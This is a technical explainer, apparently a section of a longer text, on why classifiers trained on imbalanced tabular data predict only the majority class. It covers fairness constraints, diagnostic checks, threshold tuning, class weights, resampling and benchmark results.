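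Sampling noise gives M0 another advantage. Suppose a model's true recall is 55% in both groups, and a researcher measures it on a fifth of the running example, with 48 positives in group A and 12 in group B. The measured gap will be about 13 points on average, by chance alone. M0's gap is zero on every sample. Agrawal and colleagues saw large fluctuations of this kind in test-set fairness when they applied three debiasing methods to random forests on nine tasks, with 100 train-test splits each. Debiasing sometimes made fairness worse.

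A limit on the gap can have the same effect as a penalty. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) gives an example where each group's share of missed positives may be at most 110% of the overall share. M0 meets this limit because it misses 100% of positives both in each group and overall. M1 misses 42% overall, so its limit is 46%, and it fails because it misses 50% in group B. Any model that misses more than 91% of all positives meets the limit, because the limit is then above 100%.

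### When no fair predictor beats a constant

For some data, the most accurate predictor that satisfies equal opportunity is a constant. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) that such data exist for any set of at least two possible feature values. The result covers every predictor, including those that make some decisions at random, so on such data a better network or more training can't beat the constant's accuracy without violating equal opportunity.

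Their proof divides the population into three parts. Parts 1 and 2 make up one group, and part 3 is the whole of the other. Let p be a part's share of the population and q its share of positives, all strictly between 0 and 1. The following conditions are sufficient:

- Labelling everyone positive is more accurate than labelling everyone negative.
- q₁ is below 1/2, while q₂ and q₃ are above it.
- q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1.
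- p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ < p₃q₁.

The paper also has a smaller example that does not meet the last condition but has the same outcome. Scaled up to 800 people in groups C and D, it looks like this:

| Group | Feature value | People | Positives | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 300 | 135 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

Labelling everyone positive is right for 520 people, or 65%. The most accurate rule gives a negative label to the 300 people whose probability of being positive is 0.45, and it is right for 550, or 68.75%. But its recall is 36% in group C and 100% in group D. If the labels in group C stay the same, equalising recall means missing 64% of the positives in group D as well, which lowers accuracy to about 52% at best.

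Most people in this example are positive, so the best constant predictor flags everyone. The same collapse can happen when positives are rare. Suppose, in the running example, 100 people in group A have a true probability of 0.6, and 75 people in group B have a true probability of 0.2, the highest in that group. Each set contains a quarter of its group's positives. Flagging the 100 people in group A corrects 60 predictions and makes 40 wrong, a net gain of 20. Equal opportunity then requires flagging the 75 people in group B as well, which corrects 15 predictions and makes 60 wrong, a net loss of 45. Flagging both sets therefore gives 25 fewer correct predictions than M0, which is the most accurate predictor with equal recall.

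Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. If each group has some people with a true probability above 1/2 and some below, a predictor that satisfies equal opportunity can be more accurate than the best constant predictor. When positives are rare, their proof needs only the people above 1/2. The predictor flags a fraction of them in each group, chosen to make recall equal, and every flag raises expected accuracy. The danger is therefore greatest when only one group has anyone above 1/2. If neither group does, M0 is the most accurate predictor even without a fairness constraint.

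The theorem requires uncertain labels and exactly equal recall in both groups. If the features determine the label exactly, the perfect classifier finds every positive in both groups. If recall may differ by up to 5 points, a predictor could flag 20 of the 100 people in group A and nobody in group B, and would be slightly more accurate than M0. The theorem extends to equalized odds but not to demographic parity.

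The theorem's main limit is that it is about accuracy. If a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms, flagging both sets of people in the rare-positive example saves 1,400 units compared with M0 and still keeps recall equal. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) reaches a related result for a definition of fairness based on explanations. Constraints between features can be so strong that only trivial classifiers meet the strictest version of that definition.

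### Four methods of fairness training

**Penalties.** Predicted labels change in jumps, so gradient descent usually works with a gap in average score instead. As in the weight decay calculation, using one centred feature lowers the loss of a constant-score network at a rate of π(1 − π)d, where d is the distance between the class means. It also opens a gap between the groups' average scores at a rate of π(1 − π)g, where g is the distance between the group means. With a penalty on the absolute gap, the network stays at the constant if

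λg ≥ d.

Prevalence cancels out, so class imbalance does not make it easier for the fairness penalty to keep the network collapsed. If the class means are 1 apart and the group means are 0.1 apart, the penalty weight λ must be at least 10 to keep it collapsed. A penalty on the squared gap between groups can't do this at any weight, because its slope is zero when the gap is zero.

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the main network's internal representation of that person. The main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary's task harder. A constant representation gives the adversary no information about the group, and on an imbalanced table it raises the main network's loss only slightly. In the population with three levels of risk, perfect probabilities lower the cross-entropy loss by only 0.044 compared with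 a constant score. If these probabilities capture everything that group membership reveals about the label, they also let the adversary lower its own loss by at least 0.0028, because 4% of group A and 1.5% of group B are positive. A constant is therefore better than perfect probabilities when λ is above about 15, although a representation that hides the group and keeps some of the signal may be better still.

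**Constrained reductions.** *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) minimises the error rate subject to limits on the gaps. The algorithm repeatedly trains an ordinary classifier with a separate cost for each row, raising the costs that would correct current constraint violations. The final predictor picks at random among the trained classifiers. M0 satisfies every parity constraint, so the constraints don't exclude it. The researchers note that their results also hold for other error measures, so missed positives could be given more weight.

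**Group-specific thresholding** leaves the scores unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group, so it can't make the model give every row the same score. But if it sets both thresholds above every score, every prediction will be the majority class. Lowering the thresholds fixes this without retraining.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared all four kinds of method on several census tasks. The table gives its results for predicting public health insurance coverage. The fairness violation is the largest relative difference between a group's positive rate and the overall rate. The researchers calculated these rates from scores for the AUC results and from labels for the accuracy results. A dash means that no setting they tried met the limit.

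| Method | AUC, violation below 0.05 | AUC, violation below 0.01 | Accuracy, violation below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Fairret Norm) | 81.2% | 81.2% | – |
| Adversarial (LAFTR) | 81.3% | 65.4% | – |
| Reduction (Exponentiated Gradient) | 71.1% | 70.5% | 49.6% |
| Group thresholds (Error Parity) | 69.6% | 69.5% | 78.8% |

Without any fairness method, the AUC was 81.2% and accuracy was 78.8%. The penalty did not reduce the AUC even at the tightest limit, while adversarial training cut the AUC's margin over chance by about half. The other two methods are designed to produce labels rather than scores, so their low AUCs are not a sign of collapse.

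The reduction's accuracy of 49.6% is more worrying, because always predicting the more common class is right at least half the time. Its standard error over five runs was 7.5 points, so some runs may have flagged nearly everyone. Flagging everyone gives a violation of zero under this measure, while flagging nobody gives 0/0. Defrance and colleagues don't report predicted-positive rates, which would show whether this happened. The dataset is also much less imbalanced than fraud data, so the results don't show how the methods compare when positives are very rare.

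### Fair tabular foundation models

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built FairTFM by adding an adversary to the pretraining of a small model similar to TabPFN. FairTFM learns from 300,000 synthetic tables, treating a randomly chosen column in each as the group. It can then make predictions on a new table without further training. The table below gives averages over 12 tasks from six widely used datasets.

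| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.793 | 0.828 | 0.097 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.803 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.734 | 0.780 | 0.021 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.011 |

At the strongest setting, the gap is 89% smaller than TabPFN-2.5's and AUC is 11% lower. On 120 census tasks, the same setting reduced the gap by 51% and AUC by 9%. Some of the lost AUC probably comes from the smaller underlying model rather than the fairness training.

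An average AUC of 0.737 is far above chance, so FairTFM did not generally collapse to a constant score. Kenfack and colleagues also tested how well a separate model could predict the group from FairTFM's internal representations on a census income task. At a λ of 25, the AUC for predicting the group was 0.542, compared with 0.783 from the raw columns. At a λ of 0.7, the representations still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.805.

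These figures do not rule out models that score every case below the threshold on some of the tasks. The paper reports no predicted-positive rates, recall or majority baselines, so readers can't tell how much of the smaller gap comes from flagging fewer people.

The average gap of 0.011 is doubtful because its reported standard deviation is 0.10. Absolute gaps are never negative, so with a mean of 0.011 across 12 tasks and three random seeds, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.07. The average may have been taken over signed gaps, so that gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

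The same study applied the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues to XGBoost. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.780 to about 0.777, but AUC fell from 0.803 to about 0.70. AUC fell just as far when the permitted gap was 0.9, which hardly constrains the model, so the drop comes from how the reduction combines its classifiers, not from the fairness constraint.

### Double imbalance

A dataset is doubly imbalanced when both the positive class and one of the groups are rare. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, studied this in the Bank Account Fraud data, where 1.1% of the training applications were fraudulent and 4.3% came from the older group. They compared Learning Fair Representations (LFR) with ordinary classifiers on four versions of the training data. LFR describes each row by its similarity to a set of learned prototypes and encourages the groups to use the prototypes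 equally. The table gives recall for fraud.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Random forest | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Groups balanced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels balanced | 76% | 79% | 57% |
| Both balanced | 76% | 76% | 53% |

The ordinary classifiers collapsed along with LFR, so the collapse here did not require fairness training. Balancing the labels restored recall, but balancing the groups made no difference. Yalcin and colleagues don't report predicted-positive rates. Their fairness metric is the ratio of the groups' flag rates, which is undefined in the collapsed cases, as it is for M0. In a separate test on the original data, logistic regression flagged a few applications and its ratio was 53.

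Another of their datasets gives better evidence against the fairness method itself. It has 307,511 rows, 8.07% of them positive, and appears to be the Home Credit data. When the researchers balanced both labels and groups, logistic regression found 63% of the positives and a random forest found 60%, but only three of ten LFR runs found any. LFR used a reduced set of columns, which may explain part of the difference, but a shortage of positive labels can't. On vehicle insurance claims with their original balance, however, LFR found 10% of the frauds and logistic regression found none.

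Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the degree of balancing that brought the Matthews correlation and the flag-rate ratio closest to 1, measured by the sum of the two distances. Both measures are undefined for M0, so it could not score well. For naive Bayes, the search selected a model with a ratio of 1.000, a recall of 97% and an accuracy of 11%, which implies that the model flagged about 90% of all applications and was close to flagging everything. For logistic regression, the search kept the original share of fraud but tuned the threshold, and recall on a larger test set rose to 19%. The earlier failure of logistic regression was therefore probably a below-threshold solution.

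### Stopping before the network learns a small group

Even ordinary training can pass through a stage that looks fair. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, study what they call stereotypical predictors, the solutions that training would reach if it used only the majority group. They proved that when the minority group is small and varies little, each solution for the full data lies close to a stereotypical one. For linear regression, they also calculated a minimum for the extra training needed to get from one to the other. Closing all but a share ε of the distance takes at least

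log(1/ε) / ρ,

where ρ is the largest curvature of the loss. For an ε of 0.01, this is 4.6/ρ.

In Bachoc and colleagues' experiment on Adult, the minority group was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training rows. TabNet needed 5.16 times as much training to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. Bachoc and colleagues don't report predicted-positive rates, but every woman in this group is positive, so accuracy on the group equals recall.

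If a network learns to find high-income men first, the equal opportunity difference between men and women starts near zero, grows, and shrinks only when the network learns to find high-income women too. Saving the checkpoint with the smallest difference could therefore mean saving one from before the network predicted high income for anyone.

### Constraints that exclude the trivial solution

The standard reply to these problems is that the constraint was badly specified. Nobody who wants a fair screening programme wants one that finds no disease, so the constraint should say so. A recall floor does this by requiring

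recall in group a ≥ r, for every group a.

Any floor r above zero excludes M0, and M1 meets a floor of 50% in both groups. The floor can be written in the linear form that Agarwal and colleagues use for equal opportunity, so their algorithm could enforce both the floor and a limit on the gap. The floor also prevents levelling down below r.

Other formulations can also discourage collapse. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) includes one that maximises fairness while ensuring that certain people keep the positive label an unconstrained model gave them. This excludes M0 only if the unconstrained model flags some of those people, so it can't help when that model has already collapsed. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) allows losses such as one minus the G-mean, which is 1 for M0, the worst possible value, and 0.26 for M1. With this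 loss and a penalty on the equal opportunity difference, M0 has a lower objective than M1 only if λ is above about 7.

A recall floor is consistent with the theorem by Pinzón and colleagues. In the example with rare positives, a floor of 25% forces the model to flag people in group B who are probably negative, and accuracy falls to 96.75%, 0.25 percentage points below M0's. Someone who sets the floor accepts that loss in return for finding a quarter of the positives in each group.

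A recall floor is also harder to guarantee on new data than in training. With only 60 positives in group B, a measured recall of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a model that just meets the floor in training could easily fall below it in use.

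## How can the cause be found and the minority class recovered?

A network that labels every row negative may have constant scores, useful scores that all fall below the threshold, or correct scores that are never high enough to justify flagging a row. Seven checks help tell these cases apart. They run roughly from least to most work, and the later ones are often unnecessary.

### Seven checks, in order

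The first check is the predicted-positive rate on both training and test rows. A rate of zero, or far below the prevalence, means the model predicts little except the majority class. A rate that is normal on training rows but near zero on test rows suggests the network has memorised the positive training rows.

The next step is to look at the spread of the scores. If every score is within a few thousandths of the prevalence, the network is probably at the constant-score solution. If scores run from 0.001 to 0.4, the threshold is the first thing to check. *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025) plots, for each class, the share of rows that score below each value. On this plot, a constant-score network would produce two identical vertical steps at the prevalence, while a network whose scores vary but stay below the threshold would produce two separate curves that both reach 100% before 0.5.

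A narrow spread does not prove that a network has learned nothing, so the third check is AUROC. Dividing a good model's scores by 100 squeezes them together but leaves the ranking intact. AUROC is noisy when positives are few. With P positives and N negatives, the standard error for random scores is

√((P + N + 1) / (12PN)).

On a test set with 60 positives and 1,940 negatives, the AUROC of a model that ranks rows at random has a standard error of 0.04, so it will usually fall between 0.43 and 0.57. With seven positives and 274 negatives, as in the whole *E. coli* table, the standard error is 0.11. An AUROC near 1 on training rows and near 0.5 on test rows is a sign of overfitting.

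The fourth check is the loss on each class over time. At 3% prevalence, a network that gives every row a score of 0.03 has a loss of 3.51 on positives and 0.03 on negatives, and a network that stays at these values has not left the plateau. If the loss on positives is still falling when training ends, training was too short. If it falls on training rows but rises on validation rows, the network is overfitting. A high loss on positives is not necessarily a fault, because even perfect probabilities lower it only to 2.16 in the population with three levels of risk.

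Fifth, the network should fit a small balanced subset, such as 50 positives and 50 negatives, with regularisation switched off. The training loss should fall from 0.69 to nearly zero, because an ordinary network can memorise 100 rows. If it does not, imbalance is probably not the cause. More likely causes are unscaled columns, a bad learning rate, or identical rows with different labels. Success shows only that the code can train the network to fit data, since a network can memorise random labels too.

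This check will therefore miss labels that no longer match their rows, so they need a separate inspection. In CLIMB, Liu and colleagues relabelled 10% of the minority rows as other classes and an equal number of other rows as minority. This hurt an ordinary decision tree's performance about as much as raising the imbalance ratio by 500%.

Sixth, the network should be trained from several random seeds. If it collapses in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will collapse, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one collapse. When some runs collapse and others do not, the features must contain a usable signal, and the fault lies in the starting weights or the training.

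The last check is to compare the network with baselines, ideally both logistic regression and boosted trees. Liu and Luo recommend using a strong learner such as XGBoost as a reference before trying any special method for imbalance. If XGBoost has an AUROC of 0.80 and the network has 0.50, the network has failed to learn a signal that is in the table. If every model is near 0.50, the features probably contain little information about the outcome. The comparison should use AUROC rather than predicted labels, because the baselines can also be below-threshold solutions.

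### Starting the output bias at the prevalence

If the output bias is set to log(π/(1 − π)) before training, where π is the minority-class prevalence, and the last-layer weights are small, the network starts by predicting about π for every row. At 3% prevalence, the bias is −3.48 and the first loss is about 0.13 instead of 0.69. Training then skips the steps that would only have moved the bias.

The larger benefit is for features that are not centred. Suppose that a hidden unit averages 0.5 among positives and 0.4 among negatives, so its weight should rise. When every score is 0.5, the push on the weight is

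0.015 × 0.5 − 0.485 × 0.4 = −0.19,

which is in the wrong direction because the negatives are so numerous. When every score is 0.03, the push is 0.0291 × (0.5 − 0.4), or +0.003. This is small, but it has the right sign.

The new starting point does not change where the loss is lowest or enlarge the gradient that leads away from a constant score. A network that starts there may still need long training, and its scores may remain below 0.5.

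### Moving the threshold

The natural repair for a below-threshold solution is to lower the threshold. If the scores are calibrated and the misclassification costs are known, those costs determine the new threshold. Otherwise, a search on validation rows can find one. Training rows are unsuitable because a network that has memorised its positives gives them scores near 1. Test rows are also unsuitable because the search would fit their noise and inflate the test result.

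*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* followed this procedure on 45 tasks. For each test fold, the study split the remaining rows into training and validation sets, tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on the validation set, and applied the one with the highest F1 to the test fold. F1 rose by an average of 0.059 across four types of model, and by 0.035 for an MLP.

The gain was largest, at 0.120, for imbalance ratios between 15 and 40, a range that includes the running example. It fell to 0.045 at ratios above 100. The study suggests that validation sets at such high ratios hold too few positives to locate a good threshold, though it did not test this explanation. In its separate experiment on card fraud, each validation set held only about 79 frauds, and the chosen threshold for a random forest averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

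The study also found almost no relationship between a model's calibration error and how much it gains from a new threshold (a correlation of −0.09). In the population with three levels of risk, for example, the perfect scores have no calibration error, yet lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises F1 from 0 to 0.425. Good calibration is therefore not a reason to keep the default threshold.

### What a class weight does to the scores

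A class weight multiplies the loss on every positive row by a number w. For a row with true probability p and score s, the expected loss becomes

−w p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

This is lowest when w p (1 − s) = (1 − p) s, which gives

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

In other words, the odds s/(1 − s) are w times the true odds. The score exceeds 0.5 when wp is greater than 1 − p, so the effective threshold on the true probability is

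p > 1 / (1 + w).

If a network reaches the lowest possible loss, weighting positives by w and keeping the 0.5 threshold produces the same labels as training without weights and lowering the threshold to 1/(1 + w). A weight of 20 is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.048, which is also the best threshold when a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms. The usual "balanced" weight is the imbalance ratio, 32.3 in the running example, and is equivalent to a threshold of 0.03, the prevalence.

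The labels are the same but the scores are not.

| True probability | Score with w = 20 | Score with w = 32.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Population average: 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

With balanced weights, the average score is 26% in a population where 3% are positive. A doctor who read a score of 0.67 as a 67% risk would overestimate the risk by a factor of 11. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) found this distortion in models trained to detect pneumonia. Calibration worsened as the relative weight on positives rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99 (a w of 1, 9 and 99). *Misaligned by Design* (2025) also considers a weight of 99, where the best score is high unless a case is very unlikely to be positive. By the formula above, a true probability of 0.1 would get a score of 0.92.

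Solving the same formula for p undoes the distortion:

p = s / (s + w(1 − s)).

This is the same as subtracting log(w) from the log-odds. The correction moves the scores back below 0.5, so the model again needs a lower threshold.

Weights can still be worth using, because they change training as well as the final scores. With balanced weights that average 1, the best constant score is 0.5, and the gradient for the features at that score is 8.6 times larger than without weights. This may help a network leave the plateau, as per-class gradient normalisation did in the experiments on images. But weights also make training noisier, because in a minibatch of 32 rows with one positive, that row counts for as much as all the others together.

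The formula assumes that the network cannot memorise its training rows. A network that memorises them in effect treats each true probability as 0 or 1, so the best score is 0 or 1 whatever w is. The formula also assumes that training reaches the minimum. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) reports that image networks trained with higher weights on rare classes converged to saddle points for those classes, which made them do worse on new images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions of the loss, helped them escape the saddle points.

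### Focal loss and logit adjustment

Focal loss reduces the influence of rows that the network already gets right. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − s)^γ for a positive row and by s^γ for a negative one, where s is the row's score and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, a negative row with a score of 0.03 keeps about 0.1% of its loss, while a positive row with the same score keeps 94%.

Focal loss raises low scores. If 3% of rows are positive and a network gives every row the same score, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a score of about 0.21 instead of 0.03. But the loss treats the two classes symmetrically, so the best score for a row with a true probability of 0.5 is still 0.5, and rows below 0.5 stay below it. Without a class weight, focal loss therefore leaves an ideal model's labels unchanged at a threshold of 0.5 and cannot recover positives whose true probability is lower. Adding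 a weight w on positives changes the effective threshold on the true probability to 1/(1 + w).

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, focal loss reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary cross-entropy.

Logit adjustment shifts the log-odds z by a constant that depends on the prevalence. After training, it replaces z with

z − log(π / (1 − π)),

which adds 3.48 at a prevalence of 3%. The adjusted score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original score exceeds π, so this is the same as moving the threshold to the prevalence. Another version adds log(π/(1 − π)) to z inside the loss during training and leaves it out when making predictions. In a binary network, that amounts to starting the output bias at the prevalence and later using π as the threshold. The adjusted scores are no longer probabilities for the original population, but adding the constant back restores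 them.

### Oversampling, SMOTE and undersampling

Random oversampling repeats positive rows, and repeating each one 32 times has the same average effect as a weight of 32 on the positives, including the distorted scores. Random undersampling discards negative rows. Keeping a share β of them acts like a weight of 1/β on the positives, so the same correction applies, but balancing the running example this way discards 9,400 of its 10,000 rows.

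SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new positives between existing ones. It picks a positive row x_i, chooses one of its nearest positive neighbours x_j (usually from the nearest five), and creates

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If two neighbouring patients are aged 40 and 50 and λ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 43. The method assumes that points between two positives are also likely to be positive, which can fail when the class consists of separate clusters. The *E. coli* table has only seven positives, so all its synthetic rows would lie on at most 21 line segments. Andersen and colleagues warn that SMOTE can also create impossible patients by interpolating categories or laboratory values that constrain one another.

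*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 methods that generate rows in this way. In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The review reports that in independent studies, the gains shrink with strong learners and tuned thresholds. It also estimates that 37% of applications resample the whole table before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic training row can then lie between a training positive and a test positive, which leaks information about the test set to the model and inflates its results.

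Resampling often damages calibration without improving the ranking. Andersen and colleagues found that the Brier score often worsened on their clinical tables while AUROC hardly moved. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) had already argued against imbalance corrections for logistic regression. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) recommends recalibrating tree ensembles after resampling whenever decisions depend on the probabilities.

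Neural networks may gain more from SMOTE than other models do. In the 45-task study, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised the MLP's F1 by 0.170, almost five times as much as a tuned threshold alone. For logistic regression the gain was 0.005. One possible reason is that SMOTE helped the MLP rank examples better, but another is the MLP's early stopping. The study used scikit-learn, where early stopping for this network monitors accuracy on a slice of the training data. A model that predicts only the majority class scores well on that slice from the start when it is imbalanced, but only 50% after SMOTE balances it. Stopping on the loss might have produced part of the gain without any synthetic rows. The sample of tasks is also limited, since 30 of the 45 are synthetic and the rest come from three sources.

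The effect on scores appears in the study's card fraud data, where the MLP's best threshold averaged 0.984 after SMOTE. The data have 577 legitimate payments for each fraud. If SMOTE fully balanced the classes, the correction with w = 577 turns 0.984 into a true probability of about 0.10, which is close to the average best threshold of 0.12 for logistic regression without resampling.

The correction is only approximate after SMOTE, because the synthetic positives are not distributed like real ones. Logistic recalibration is an alternative that does not need w. It takes fresh rows with the original class balance and fits

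corrected log-odds = a + b × (original log-odds).

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested recalibration in simulations where each patient's true risk was known. Recalibrating on 500 rows helped badly calibrated models. Recalibrating on only 100 rows usually did harm, as did recalibrating a model that had already learned from 3,000 rows from the same population. At 3% prevalence, 500 rows contain only about 15 positives.

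### What two large benchmarks found

CLIMB compares 29 methods for handling class imbalance on 73 real tabular datasets, using decision trees throughout. The table below gives its averages, in percent, for the 15 datasets with imbalance ratios between 10 and 50.

| Method | AUPRC | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 34.9 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Random undersampling | 23.6 | 51.2 | 63.6 |
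| Random oversampling | 34.1 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| SMOTE | 34.3 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| Class weights | 34.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| UnderBagging | 41.9 | 62.9 | 72.1 |
| OverBagging | 45.0 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Self-paced ensemble | 47.1 | 65.5 | 70.7 |

The simple methods mostly made the tree slightly worse, and undersampling made its AUPRC much worse. The last three methods train many trees and combine them. UnderBagging gives each tree a different random sample of the negatives, so the ensemble discards less information. OverBagging trains the trees on oversampled data instead. A self-paced ensemble chooses the negatives for each new tree according to how well the existing trees predict them.

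Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles are critical for imbalanced data. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of balancing from that of averaging, because the baseline is one tree trained without balancing, while the ensembles have 100 trees. Averaging many trees improves the ranking on balanced tables too. Oversampling with one tree lowered AUPRC from 34.9 to 34.1, while oversampling with 100 trees raised it to 45.0, which suggests that most of the gain came from averaging.

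At imbalance ratios above 50, UnderBagging had a higher balanced accuracy than a single unbalanced tree (87.3% vs. 74.6%) but a lower macro F1 (59.8% vs. 74.0%). It found more positives and produced many more false alarms, which a higher threshold might have reduced.

TILBench, Liu and Luo's benchmark, tests more than 40 methods on 57 tables and applies every resampling method to XGBoost, a stronger starting point. These are its averages on the 34 tables with two classes, again in percentages.

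| Type of method | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Resampling before XGBoost | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| Class weights and modified losses | 68.4 | 82.5 |
| Ensembles designed for imbalance | 64.0 | 82.2 |

The paper calls the second measure G-mean, but with two classes its formula reduces to balanced accuracy. M0 would therefore score 50% on it, rather than the zero it scores on the usual G-mean.

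The self-paced ensemble had the highest F1 of any single method, at 73.9, followed by XGBoost with a weighted cross-entropy loss, at 73.0. Ensembles took the top five places on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows. On tables with more than 10,000 rows, versions of XGBoost with modified losses took four of the top five. Methods for handling imbalance added little when there were three or more classes. The best of them, SMOTE, had an F1 of 75.8, compared with 74.6 for XGBoost alone.

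Weighted losses look better in TILBench than in CLIMB, and the decision threshold may be part of the reason. Liu and Luo describe tuning the models' settings but not the threshold. By the derivation above, a weighted XGBoost at a threshold of 0.5 behaves much like an unweighted one at a lower threshold. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain in F1 tuning the threshold alone would have produced.

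Neither benchmark provides much evidence about neural networks. A single decision tree often splits its rows until each leaf holds one class, in which case extra copies of a positive change little. A network learns in small steps from averaged gradients, so extra copies or class weights can change whether it leaves the plateau. Both papers list deep learning as a subject for future work. The idea behind UnderBagging is easy to apply to networks. In the running example, about 32 networks, each trained on all 300 positives and a different 300 negatives, would use nearly every row. Their average score would still need the correction for undersampling.

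### Is TabPFN biased or only badly thresholded?

TabPFN does not update its weights on a new dataset, so it cannot use class weights or focal loss. McDowell and colleagues therefore tested four corrections that change either its labelled rows or its threshold. The table gives averages over 11 datasets in which 5% to 30% of the labelled rows are positive.

| Correction | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
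|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Threshold equal to π | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Discarding negatives | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Repeating positives | 0.621 | 0.259 |
| Generating synthetic positives | 0.691 | 0.407 |

Repeating positives was worse than doing nothing, which McDowell and colleagues attribute to TabPFN fitting the repeated rows too closely. Discarding negatives worked almost as well as moving the threshold, and it reduces TabPFN's computation, which grows with the square of the number of labelled rows.

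The reported majority bias may come only from the balanced test sets. One way to check is to multiply the odds of each score by (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of positives among the labelled rows. This converts the scores to the balanced population. If π is 10%, a calibrated score of 0.3 becomes 0.79. If the converted scores match the frequencies observed in the test set, the model has no bias beyond the change in prevalence.

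For calibrated scores, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals π, the proportion of positives. If TabPFN underestimated the probability of the positive class, the best threshold would be below π. In a threshold experiment on a table of chess endgames with 500 labelled rows, the best threshold was close to π at each of four prevalences from 5% to 50%, which suggests that TabPFN did not underestimate this probability.

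Ebrahim's simulation tests calibration without any change in prevalence, comparing a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, with a penalised logistic regression that forces the average predicted risk to equal the observed rate. With 3% positives, the two were equally accurate about the overall level of risk in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with at least 1,000 labelled rows. TabPFN was better in one setting, and the result was unclear in three. For this version at least, when the model predicts no positives at 3% prevalence, the main cause is the default threshold.

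Another pretrained model, TabICLv2, did underestimate risk. With 3,000 labelled rows and a true average risk of 3%, its average prediction was about 2.4%. The likely cause is its built-in softmax temperature of 0.9, which divides the log-odds and so moves scores closer to 0 or 1. At 10% prevalence, changing the temperature to 1.0 raised the share of adequately calibrated models from about 10% to between 62% and 71%. This bias cannot make a model predict only the majority class at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by 0.9 never changes their sign. But it matters at lower thresholds. For example, a case with a true probability of 0.03 gets a score of 0.021, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss it.

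A model that is well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated on a particular table. With 3% positives and 3,000 labelled rows, only 35% to 50% of the samples produced an adequately calibrated model, with either TabPFN-3.5 or logistic regression. When the prevalence changed between hospitals or countries, no model stayed well calibrated. In a sepsis dataset where the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, recalibration on 500 local patients cut the average calibration error from 0.12–0.14 to about 0.03. A threshold of π should therefore use the prevalence among the model's labelled rows, and the scores need recalibration before use in a population with a different prevalence.

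### A lower threshold can reveal a recall gap

Suppose that the three levels of risk in the running example are divided between the groups as follows.

| True probability | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 420 | 80 |
| 0.06 | 1,260 | 240 |
| 0.005 | 4,320 | 3,680 |

On average, this gives 240 positives in group A and 60 in group B, as before. A network with perfect scores flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5. The next table shows the results of applying one lower threshold to both groups.

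| Threshold | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Gap | Precision, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0/0 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 45% | 14 points | 34% |
| 0.048 | 91% | 69% | 22 points | 13% |

Lowering the threshold raises the equal opportunity difference from zero to 22 points, although the scores are unchanged and perfectly calibrated in both groups, and precision is equal. The gap comes from the features, which contain less information for identifying the positives in group B. About 31% of those positives are at the lowest level of risk, compared with 9% in group A. At a threshold of 0.5, the network missed every positive in both groups, which hid this difference.

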